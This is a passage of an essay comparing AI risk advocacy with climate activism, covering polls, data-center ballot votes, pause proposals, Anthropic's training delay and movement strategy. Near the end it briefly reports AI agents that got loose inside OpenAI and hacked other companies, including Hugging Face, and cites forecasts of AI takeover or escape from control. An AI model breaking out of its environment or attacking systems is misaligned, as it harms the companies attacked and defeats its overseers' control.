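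The single factor gives her question some force. A principle about who should sentence defendants is a reason to oppose legal AI but not AI art, so a person who opposes both needs either two principles or a broader one. Someone who boycotts a company for its treatment of workers, for example, has a broader principle and will refuse everything the company sells, useful or not. But a boycotter can normally say what the company would have to change, and it is fair to ask someone who refuses all AI what would have to change.

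### Killer robots and other military AI

Weapons are a useful test of whether a principled objection to one use of AI spreads to others, because the principle that machines should never make life-and-death decisions is easy to state. In a preregistered survey in January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about this principle (*Beyond Killer Robots*, 2026).

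They asked about six military uses of AI, three involving lethal force and three not. In each group, one AI advised a human, one acted under human control, and one acted alone. If the principled objection extends across uses, people who hold it should be less supportive of all six, including a system that only advises on decisions in which nobody gets hurt.

Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. People who opposed lethal autonomy on principle were less likely to accept it, but their objection made much less difference to their support for the other uses. The best predictor of support across all six uses was how beneficial people thought AI was in general, followed by how hawkish they were about foreign policy.

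So people can refuse one use of a technology absolutely and judge the rest on other grounds. Campaigners can likewise reject nuclear weapons absolutely and judge nuclear power on other grounds, although the German movement opposed both. The result is about a narrow principle and doesn't contradict the finding that a general attitude to AI carries over from one use to another. Jungherr and colleagues also found such an attitude. They measured it as belief in AI's benefits, whereas Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues measured it as moral sentiment. Researchers would need to ask both sets of questions in one survey to show whether these are different things.

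Jungherr and colleagues also found that people who saw more risk in AI were more willing to let armies use it, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They suggest that some people see military AI as dangerous but strategically necessary, because if the technology is that powerful, their own side should have it. The same reasoning could apply to AI in general, so persuading people that AI is dangerous will not necessarily persuade them to slow it down.

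### Democrats and Republicans

American opinion on AI divides by party, but so far only moderately. The table gives figures from polls in September and October 2026.

| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too quickly (AP-NORC) | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 points |
| More anxious than hopeful about AI (Navigator) | 46% | 34% | 12 points |
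| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator) | 74% | 61% | 13 points |

Majorities of both parties think AI is moving too fast, according to the AP-NORC poll reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). The parties disagree more about how serious the risks are, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

Support for regulation is broader. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of Americans want more regulation of AI and 12% want less. Even among people who love the technology, 57% want more. Independents were the least supportive, at 56%, so support doesn't fall steadily from left to right. Navigator works mainly for progressives, but Rasmussen Reports, which conservatives tend to prefer, also found that nearly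 two-thirds of voters want government regulation.

These gaps look more like those in the early years of the climate dispute than today's. In 1997, the parties were only 15 points apart on Gallup's question about global warming. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, and it can't show whether party division over AI will follow the same path.

In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans thought the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. They disagreed more about limiting environmental harm and competing with other countries, which hints at where a wider split might open. An argument against AI based on its carbon emissions may therefore bring an existing party dispute into the debate over AI.

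Competition with China may divide people even when they agree about the danger of AI. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether slowing down and perhaps falling behind would be acceptable, and Donald Trump's voters in particular wanted to keep the lead. Better evidence of danger might not settle this disagreement, because both sides could accept the evidence and still weigh the danger against the race differently.

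Voters don't clearly trust either party more on AI. In September 2026, a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small lead on whom voters trust to handle it (Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant lead. In an AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. Most voters think both Trump's administration and Congress take the risks too lightly, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). Merkley and Stecula's research suggests that voters learned their views on climate change largely from party leaders. If so, AI may stay less partisan as long as voters have no leader they trust on it.

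The 63% who think AI could destroy humanity would come to more than 160 million American adults, almost none of whom belong to an advocacy group. "A real possibility" can mean a 1% chance to one person and a 50% chance to another, and people can believe in a danger without making it their top priority. In Navigator's poll, 21% placed AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. That was three times the figure for December 2025, but 61% named inflation and the cost of living.

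### The votes on data centers

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on whether to restrict the construction of data centers, the buildings that house AI's computers. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 such local measures in 10 states. Data centers lost 40 of these votes and won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

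In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) reports that 77% of voters in these local contests rejected data center development. This figure is not an estimate of national opinion, because more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, and citizens collect signatures in places where people are already angry.

Most of the anger had local causes. An organizer in northern Florida told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centers at almost every door. Others objected to air pollution and water use, and Black environmental groups, which had fought Elon Musk's xAI facility in Memphis, wanted a say in what companies build near their homes. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds land use and local control to these concerns.

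A person can vote for a ban on these grounds and still use ChatGPT. The votes are therefore poor evidence of moral opposition to AI, and even poorer evidence that voters fear extinction. A yes-or-no ballot also doesn't show whether voters felt that no benefit could justify a data center in their town, or would have accepted one that paid for its own power station and cut their bills.

The campaigns were not all partisan. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group that supported charter amendments in ten cities and villages. All ten passed, several with more than 70% of the vote. But Democratic candidates for higher office also campaigned on the issue. In Texas, the Democrat elected governor had called for a moratorium, and in Georgia, Democrats won control of the commission that regulates utilities after campaigns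 in which power bills were a major issue. If opposition to data centers becomes a Democratic cause, Republicans who now share it may begin to withdraw their support, as they did with climate policy in the 1990s.

### What is missing about advocates

None of the studies described here measured sacred values, identity fusion or openness to evidence among AI risk advocates. This is the most important gap in the comparison with climate activists. The moralization study examined whether members of the public would use AI, whereas advocates' main claim is about what will happen if companies build far more powerful AI.

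Instead, there is journalism and self-criticism. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a survey that asked 17 prominent AI safety experts about their community's mistakes. Their main complaints were that the community argued too theoretically and was too insular. Insularity is a risk factor for motivated reasoning, since people who mostly talk to each other seldom hear good objections. But the experts were criticizing their own side, which closed-minded people rarely do, and a sample of 17 is too small to represent the movement.

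The same article has signs of flexibility about tactics. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute long treated persuading the public as a distraction but later took it up. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, complains that the field won't try most things "unless there's absolute concrete proof" that they will work. Neither example shows how advocates respond to evidence that the danger is smaller than they thought.

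In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly written about existential risk from AI and posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public forum. PauseAI condemned the attack. If the accusation is true, he was willing to risk prison for the cause, but a devoted actor is fused with a group that shares his values, and PauseAI rejected what he is accused of doing. One defendant's case also doesn't show how thousands of other people think.

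To distinguish between the movement's demands, a survey could begin by asking advocates whether a company should be allowed to run a superintelligent system if it could show, to the satisfaction of the scientists they trust most, that the system was safe. Someone who wants a pause only because of the danger should say yes or explain what else worries them. An advocate who still says no has a different objection, perhaps about who would control the system or whether anyone should build it at all, and better evidence about safety would not change their mind.

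## Does the climate comparison hold for AI risk advocacy?

People who hold up climate activism as a warning to AI risk advocates rarely spell out their reasoning. It amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. Climate activists held some values as absolute.
2. Those values closed them to useful evidence.
3. AI risk advocates hold commitments of the same kind.
4. The two situations are alike in the ways that matter.

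The conclusion is that AI risk advocates are likely to make similar errors.

The argument needs all four premises to be true. If each independently had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be 24%. The conclusion could still be right if the argument failed, since motivated reasoning is common in every group, including the staff of AI companies. But then the climate case would add nothing to what psychologists already know.

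### The premises about climate activists

Some climate activists speak of absolute values, as the HOME Alliance does about the Earth's integrity. Nobody knows how many activists hold such values, because psychologists have mostly tested protected values on students and members of the public. About a third of the climate campers Corry and Reiner studied would have used carbon capture with biomass, so that third had no absolute rule against carbon capture.

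Showing that activists made mistakes is easier than showing that absolute values caused those mistakes. Closing Germany's reactors caused deaths, but most of the country had supported it. Some of the local organizers who avoided talking about adaptation said they were protecting their own morale. None of the studies described so far tested whether climate activists changed their minds when given strong evidence against their position.

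The choice of climate activism as the comparison also matters. In an online exchange about PauseAI, a critic wrote that it seemed quite uncertain whether environmentalism had done more good than harm. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, replied that they could play "reference class tennis all day", and named the abolitionists, the suffragettes and the civil rights movement. Many abolitionists held an absolute value, that slavery was wrong whatever its economic benefits, and few people now think it misled them. Miller's list is biased toward movements that won, because people remember those. But it shows that absolute values don't reliably mislead a movement.

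### What advocates say they would accept

Nobody has measured sacred values among AI risk advocates, so for now the best evidence is what they write. Their main argument is a chain of factual claims. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) sets out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that AI will not stop at human ability, that superintelligent AI will very probably pursue goals, that those goals will very probably be the wrong ones, and that building such a system would be lethal. Evidence against any of these claims would weaken the case for a halt. An objection to felling a forest no matter how large the benefit doesn't depend on facts in this way.

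Their demands also come with conditions. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, also at MIRI, propose an international agreement that would halt dangerous AI development until it can proceed without the risk of catastrophe, but let people keep using today's safe systems. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, proposed in July 2026 that governments delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it. The group would have no reason to name a year if it thought superintelligence was wrong in itself.

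A condition can still be too strict for anything to meet. In Baron and Leshner's wheat experiment, some participants demanded a certainty of safety that they also thought impossible. The condition "until development can proceed without these risks" could also be impossible to meet if it meant no risk at all. Advocates could clarify it by saying what probability of catastrophe they would accept and who would have to estimate it.

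### Adaptation as second best

*Notes from the other existential risk*, written by a climate campaigner, suggests that AI safety advocates may be repeating the climate movement's neglect of adaptation. Adapting to AI would mean making society better able to cope with the harm it does, for example by fixing software flaws before criminals find them or helping people who lose their jobs. It quotes researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, who argue that controlling which systems companies build becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Such controls also block useful applications along with harmful ones, so the researchers want governments to work on adaptation as well.

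AI risk advocates who put prevention first have a reason that most climate activists lacked. Bensinger and colleagues expect superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. If they are right, adaptation can't help with the outcome these advocates fear most. De Moor made a similar point about runaway warming, but few climate scientists think that warming will kill everyone.

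This is a good reason to rank prevention first, but it doesn't justify ignoring adaptation. A hospital that has secured its computers against criminals is also harder for an out-of-control AI to attack, and it benefits from the work even if superintelligence never arrives. Advocates who expect superintelligence within two years may reply that adaptation takes too long, so the disagreement is partly about when superintelligence will arrive.

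It is unclear how common the neglect is. The campaigner had only started reading about AI that summer and suggests the parallel tentatively. Researchers could ask AI protesters to choose between prevention and protection, as they asked climate strikers in 2019.

### Partial measures that make AI look safe

Advocates sometimes fear that a modest safety measure will make continued development look acceptable. Transformer reports concerns about "safetywashing", in which a company points to its safety research while building ever more powerful models. Climate campers feared the same effect from carbon capture, and opponents of solar geoengineering fear it from research into that technology, though experiments on the public have found little sign of it.

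*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a LessWrong post, gives a more specific reason. It responds to Anton Leicht, an AI policy writer who favours transparency rules, then outside audits, then narrow interventions for any remaining danger. The post objects that a main purpose of transparency and audits is to find out whether a system is too dangerous, and that people who propose them never say what should happen if it is.

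This is a fair question, and asking it doesn't mean rejecting audits. The same author says that some advocates would be happy with the slowdown from a ban on new data centers, even if the ban lacked other things they want. In Washington State, by contrast, several environmental groups withheld support from a carbon tax because of its flaws.

Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay from the months after ChatGPT's launch, predicts that small early victories will build momentum for larger ones. Its author mentions the opposite view, that small victories relieve the pressure for change, but thinks the history of climate policy doesn't support it. Researchers could test the prediction by checking whether states with weak AI laws pass stronger ones sooner than similar states with none.

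### Six weeks that bought two or three days

In late 2026, advocates had a chance to judge a partial version of what they had been asking for. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November he revealed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

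According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. It mainly wanted time to improve the model's security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

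The next day, the AI Futures Project published its own estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). In the group's model, the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it to help build the next one. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system speeds up the development of its successor. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland estimated the effect of a waiting period. Gould and Bostock (2026) also did so in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence).

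| Step | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities (Lifland) | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | About 2 months |
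| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all office work (Lifland) | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 126 days |

Gould and Bostock say the waits achieve little because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They point out that Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two. Their estimates don't independently confirm Lifland's, since both use the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large and thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low.

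Lifland wants AI development to slow down. When a leading company took a step in that direction, he calculated how small the step was and published the result, even though campaigners have an obvious motive to exaggerate their victories. A climate campaigner would be doing the same if they spent years demanding that a coal plant close, then calculated that closing it would barely affect global temperatures.

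But Lifland also had a motive to find the effect small. He thinks the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, and evidence that half-measures barely work supports that. It counts more in his favour that he didn't dismiss the half-measures. He called the 14-day wait "non-negligible", praised Amodei for publishing his reasoning, and supported his proposals for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies. An even better test would be whether the AI Futures Project would publish a model result showing that a safety measure it had opposed worked well.

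The estimates also measure only time. Anthropic delayed the training mainly to improve security and alignment, and a model of how fast AI advances can't show whether the delay improved either.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was much less patient. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he wrote that the inadequacy of 14 days nearly left him speechless. He held this view even though he assumed there would be six more generations of models before the critical point. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's estimate.

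Häggström objects to slowing down rather than stopping. He compares Anthropic to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who offers to slow down a little. If the fog never lifts, slowing down only delays the car's fall over the edge. But if the fog is lifting, because researchers are learning how to make AI safe, driving slowly gives the driver a better chance of seeing the edge in time. Evidence about how fast safety research is progressing should therefore matter to both Häggström and Amodei.

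### Working with AI companies

Climate campers overwhelmingly distrusted energy companies, and some AI activists have deliberately adopted the same attitude. Felix de Simone, an organizer at PauseAI US who used to work in environmental policy, told Transformer that the climate movement had taught him not to trust industry or let it set the narrative. He pointed out that Exxon had lied about fossil fuels, and complained that some people in AI safety still think of certain companies as the "good guys". In the survey of AI safety experts that Transformer described, Daniel Filan, a researcher at the independent evaluator METR, said "you might think that something was going wrong" if people who were very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

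Other advocates think it is best to approach the companies directly. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, the first item on Jurkovic's (2026) list of the most promising strategies is persuading companies to slow down or pause without waiting for governments. Jurkovic also wants outside assessors to work with the companies' staff. Many people who worry about AI catastrophe already work for these companies. So advocates do not generally refuse to cooperate with them, but they disagree about strategy.

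The companies also differ from Exxon in that many AI developers talk openly about the dangers of their work, whereas few people in the fossil fuel industry used to acknowledge the climate problem, as Second Thoughts points out. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, discusses a 2026 open letter, signed by some of these developers, that asked governments to "pace" AI development. An advocate can still predict that commercial pressure will beat good intentions, but a company that gives up money or time for safety is evidence against that prediction. Someone who would dismiss any such step as public relations would not let that evidence change their mind.

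### The date of AGI as a cliff

*Notes from the other existential risk* suggests that people are starting to treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly anything a human mind can, as the point where danger suddenly begins, much as they treat the 1.5°C target. They argue at length about when AGI will arrive, how to define it and which tests would detect it, but the campaigner who wrote the piece doubts that the technology will go from safe to dangerous overnight.

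Advocates have reason to care about dates. In November 2026, Jurkovic's median estimate for the arrival of superintelligence was perhaps early 2028 if nobody slowed it down, and he expected AI to greatly accelerate AI research during 2027. If so, a campaign that succeeds in 2029 may be too late. Jurkovic concluded that most people without technical skills who work on AI safety have plans that are too slow to matter, and that they should try to get a pause or a sharp slowdown within 6 to 12 months.

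Some harm from AI may also come suddenly, at a real threshold. Second Thoughts agrees that most harms from AI will grow gradually, but makes one exception for the point at which AI could escape human control. Nobody knows where that point is, so policy can't depend on its exact location.

Even a sincere deadline carries two risks. If 2028 passes without disaster, opponents will say the advocates were wrong, and tired supporters may agree. A median forecast of early 2028 leaves about a 50% chance of a later date, so a 2028 without disaster would not be surprising, but this is as hard to explain in a slogan as the long-term average in the Paris Agreement. Advocates may also abandon slow work, such as building support in both parties, and later find that they had ten years to do it.

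The campaigner's solution is to look for preparations that would be useful under any forecast. Fist and colleagues offer their "low-regret" policies with the same aim. Jurkovic could reply that such policies may be too weak to prevent a catastrophe in 2027.

### What a pause would cost

AI risk advocates have to weigh the benefits that a pause would delay, just as climate activists have to weigh the cost of cutting emissions. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He has a personal reason to care about that delay, because his father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it. He also has a commercial reason, because he runs a company that earns its money from AI.

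A simple calculation shows how large it might be. Suppose that safe, advanced AI would save 20 million lives a year, and that a pause delays it by five years. The pause costs 100 million lives. There are about 8 billion people alive, so it saves more lives than it costs if it reduces the chance of human extinction by more than

100 million ÷ 8 billion = 1.25 percentage points.

Someone who thinks the risk is 20% and that a pause would halve it should readily support the pause, while someone who thinks the risk is 1% should oppose it.

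The answer also depends on how long the pause lasts. A pseudonymous LessWrong user, wolajacy (2026), argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that rapid progress depends on heavy investment, which would dry up during a pause and be hard to restart. If the resulting slump delayed the benefits by 50 years, a billion lives would be lost in this example, and the pause would have to reduce the risk by 12.5 percentage points to offset this.

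Leicht has a related worry, according to *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*. He thinks AI is developing under fairly good conditions, with several competing companies and democracies in control of the supply chain. He worries that a pause would end those conditions and that the next attempt might begin under worse ones. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* answers that a pause is meant to provide time to improve the situation. In a reply, Leicht accepted that he had not developed his argument well, but predicted that determined groups would look for other routes to advanced AI, perhaps ones designed to escape notice.

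Advocates address the losses a pause would cause partly through the design of their proposals. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing AI, which may already be good enough to speed up some medical research. Readers might expect an essay asking funders to support a movement for a pause to estimate these losses, but da Rui and Fournes admit that theirs contains relatively little about the merits of the proposal. They explain that PauseAI's daily work is building the movement.

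Counting everyone who might ever live pushes the 1.25-point threshold close to zero. Treating their loss as infinitely bad removes the threshold, so any reduction in risk would justify a pause of any length. Colyvan and colleagues found the same problem with giving a forest infinite value. wolajacy thinks that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and could claim that this loss is infinite too, so advocates who want evidence to matter have to use finite numbers.

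### Where the two cases differ

Billions of people and companies emit greenhouse gases, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI. *Notes from the other existential risk* suggests this may make AI the easier problem. Having so few developers also makes it more reasonable to put prevention first. This advantage may not last if more companies and countries catch up. Lifland thinks America's lead over China is already far too short for the years of slowdown he wants, so the slowdown would require an agreement with China. If China refused, he would want development to resume, but as slowly as America could manage without falling behind.

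AI also promises great benefits, which the same climate campaigner considers the hardest obstacle to any call for restraint. The campaigner writes that nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, because coal and oil heated homes and powered hospitals for more than a century. Wind and solar power can now supply much of that energy, but Second Thoughts doubts that safe AI will ever beat unsafe AI on price in the same way. A mistaken refusal could therefore do more harm in the case of AI, because there may be no substitute for what people give up.

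Climate activists can cite the IPCC, and critics can point out when they ignore it. AI risk has nothing comparable. Many senior researchers have signed a statement that the risk of extinction should be a global priority, but they don't agree on its size. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton as calling a 10% chance within 20 years a reasonable number, and elsewhere as putting the risk above 50%. Without an agreed figure, critics can't fault advocates for ignoring one, but anyone can choose whichever expert suits them, as people on both sides of the climate debate can do with economic models.

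Evidence about AI arrives much faster than evidence about climate change, where activists often have to wait decades to learn whether a forecast was right. In their anniversary review of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) list events from the year since it came out, including AI agents that got loose inside OpenAI and then hacked other companies.

People do seem to be revising their views. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how several forecasters changed their predictions after METR reported in November 2026 on how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, now thinks that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and calls for a pause. Mowshowitz also notes that there are many sceptics. These revisions are only moderate evidence of openness, because news that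 AI is advancing quickly supports what worried people already believed. A harder test will be whether they revise their views if progress stalls.

Fast evidence can also be ambiguous. Scientists measure warming in degrees, but Second Thoughts points out that the danger from AI has no such scale. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, many people called it a warning shot, while others stressed that the agents had been in a test with their safeguards deliberately turned off. Motivated reasoning is easiest when events are ambiguous, so quick feedback will help advocates less than it would if everyone agreed on what counted as a bad result.

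These differences make the climate case a poor basis for predicting how often AI risk advocates will be mistaken. They do suggest that prevention deserves more priority for AI than it did for the climate, and that the losses from a pause deserve more attention than climate activists usually gave to the losses from abandoning a technology.

### Whether to build a mass movement

A movement can become rigid even when its members are open-minded, if nobody can change its demands. This is one of Leicht's main arguments in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, shortly before PauseAI and similar groups began to grow quickly.

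Leicht points out that experts don't yet know which policies would make AI safe, and keep changing their minds as the technology changes. A movement formed a few years ago might have demanded a pause at the level of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, or special rules for any system trained with more than a certain amount of computing. Both demands would be unworkable now. A small group of specialists can drop an outdated demand, but thousands of people who joined because of it may see the change as betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling, but nobody can see whether the risk of extinction from AI is falling.

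He expects such a movement to drift towards issues that are easier to rally around, such as jobs, the environment and anger at technology companies. A survey that *Notes from the other existential risk* attributes to Anthropic offers some support for this, with 64% of people worried about job losses and only 27% about AI escaping control. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI, told Transformer that passionate people with a poor understanding of the subject would overwhelm any alliance with broader anti-AI groups. He gave data centers' water use as an example of where the two sides disagree.

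Leicht also thinks organizing could undermine the support that already exists. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a ban on state AI laws from a federal bill, partly because they believed public opposition to the ban was genuine. If safety groups had spent money stirring up that opposition, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as fake. He would rather fund groups that speak for people with a specific interest, such as young people, workers or artists.

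Da Rui and Fournes have tried to design PauseAI so it can grow without drifting. Local chapters run their own activities but must follow a few founding documents, and the central organization can take away their right to use the name. The leaders have also published a list of ways the movement could fail, with warning signs for each, such as supporters starting to describe themselves as opposed to technology. These rules are better suited to preventing drift than to preventing rigidity. They keep every chapter loyal to the pause, and Leicht fears that loyalty if the pause turns out to be the wrong demand.

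*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* offers a different reply, arguing that an anti-AI movement is already forming and will exist with or without safety advocates, so they should join it and try to steer it. Leicht agrees that the movement will form but doubts that advocates can steer it precisely enough. He fears that they will help to win a pause in one country while the rest of the world continues developing AI. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* calls this implausible because advocates would need just enough power to do harm but not enough to get what they want.

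A bill in Congress partly bears out Leicht's predictions. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a ban on building data centers, which Leicht attacked in *Press Play To Continue* as bad policy and worse politics. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* accepts that Sanders is sincerely worried about AI's dangers but finds the bill more scattershot than his speeches, as Leicht predicted. However, Leicht also expected such a bill to lack export controls, and this one would ban the export of advanced American AI chips to countries without laws against AI's dangers. Someone concerned about the international race evidently influenced it.

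Jeffrey Heninger, who traced how environmentalism became partisan, favours a broad AI safety movement but wants it to avoid the environmentalists' mistakes. When he wrote his advice for AI Impacts, AI safety reminded him of climate change in the 1980s, with most of the public still undecided. Based on that history, he mainly recommends that advocates make allies in both parties and keep trying after one party starts to turn away.

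Heninger thinks activists should keep factual claims separate from policy demands, because people who reject the policy will otherwise start to reject the facts. Keeping them separate would also help activists stay open to evidence. Someone who has always said "AI is dangerous, so we need a pause" as a single thought will find it harder to notice when evidence affects only the claim about danger or only the case for a pause.

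Heninger's advice is difficult to follow in full. He recommends local campaigns because they cut across party lines, as the votes against data centers in November 2026 did. But he also warns against letting a local partnership define the movement, which will be hard to prevent for a group that recruits people over their electricity bills. His caution against learning too much from one movement's history applies to any lesson from environmentalism, including the one about sacred values.

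### The alarm at OpenAI's offices

The risk of violence is the most serious objection to a mass movement. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an internal alert that an activist linked to Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees" (Wilkins, *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat*). The company told staff to take off their badges when they left the building and not to wear the OpenAI logo (WIRED, *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*). Stop AI and PauseAI both publicly condemned all violence.

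Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* blames the way advocates talk. The activist had reportedly said that almost anything he did was justifiable because OpenAI was going to kill everyone. This is reasoning from infinite value again, applied by one person to his own conduct. If the alternative is certain extinction, hardly any act looks too extreme. An absolute value, in the form of a rule against hurting people that no benefit can override, would have been a safeguard here.

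Believing that AI could cause human extinction can't be enough to make someone violent, since many thousands of people believe it and almost none of them attack anybody. Transformer adds that climate activists spent decades telling the public that civilization was at stake, without provoking the attacks on oil executives we would expect if such beliefs were enough. It also suggests that political organizing gives angry people an alternative to violence.

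But organizations can be careless with words. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, parted ways with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him. Recordings had surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' labs. He said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would want to shut AI down.

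Leicht fears that the public will blame every safety researcher for the worst thing any protester does. The research he cites suggests that radical environmental protest can help moderates, but only if people see them as clearly separate from the radicals. Da Rui and Fournes therefore promise to quickly and publicly dissociate PauseAI from anyone who advocates violence. They can expel a member or disown a chapter, but they have much less influence over someone who only posts on PauseAI's public forum, as did the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home five months later.
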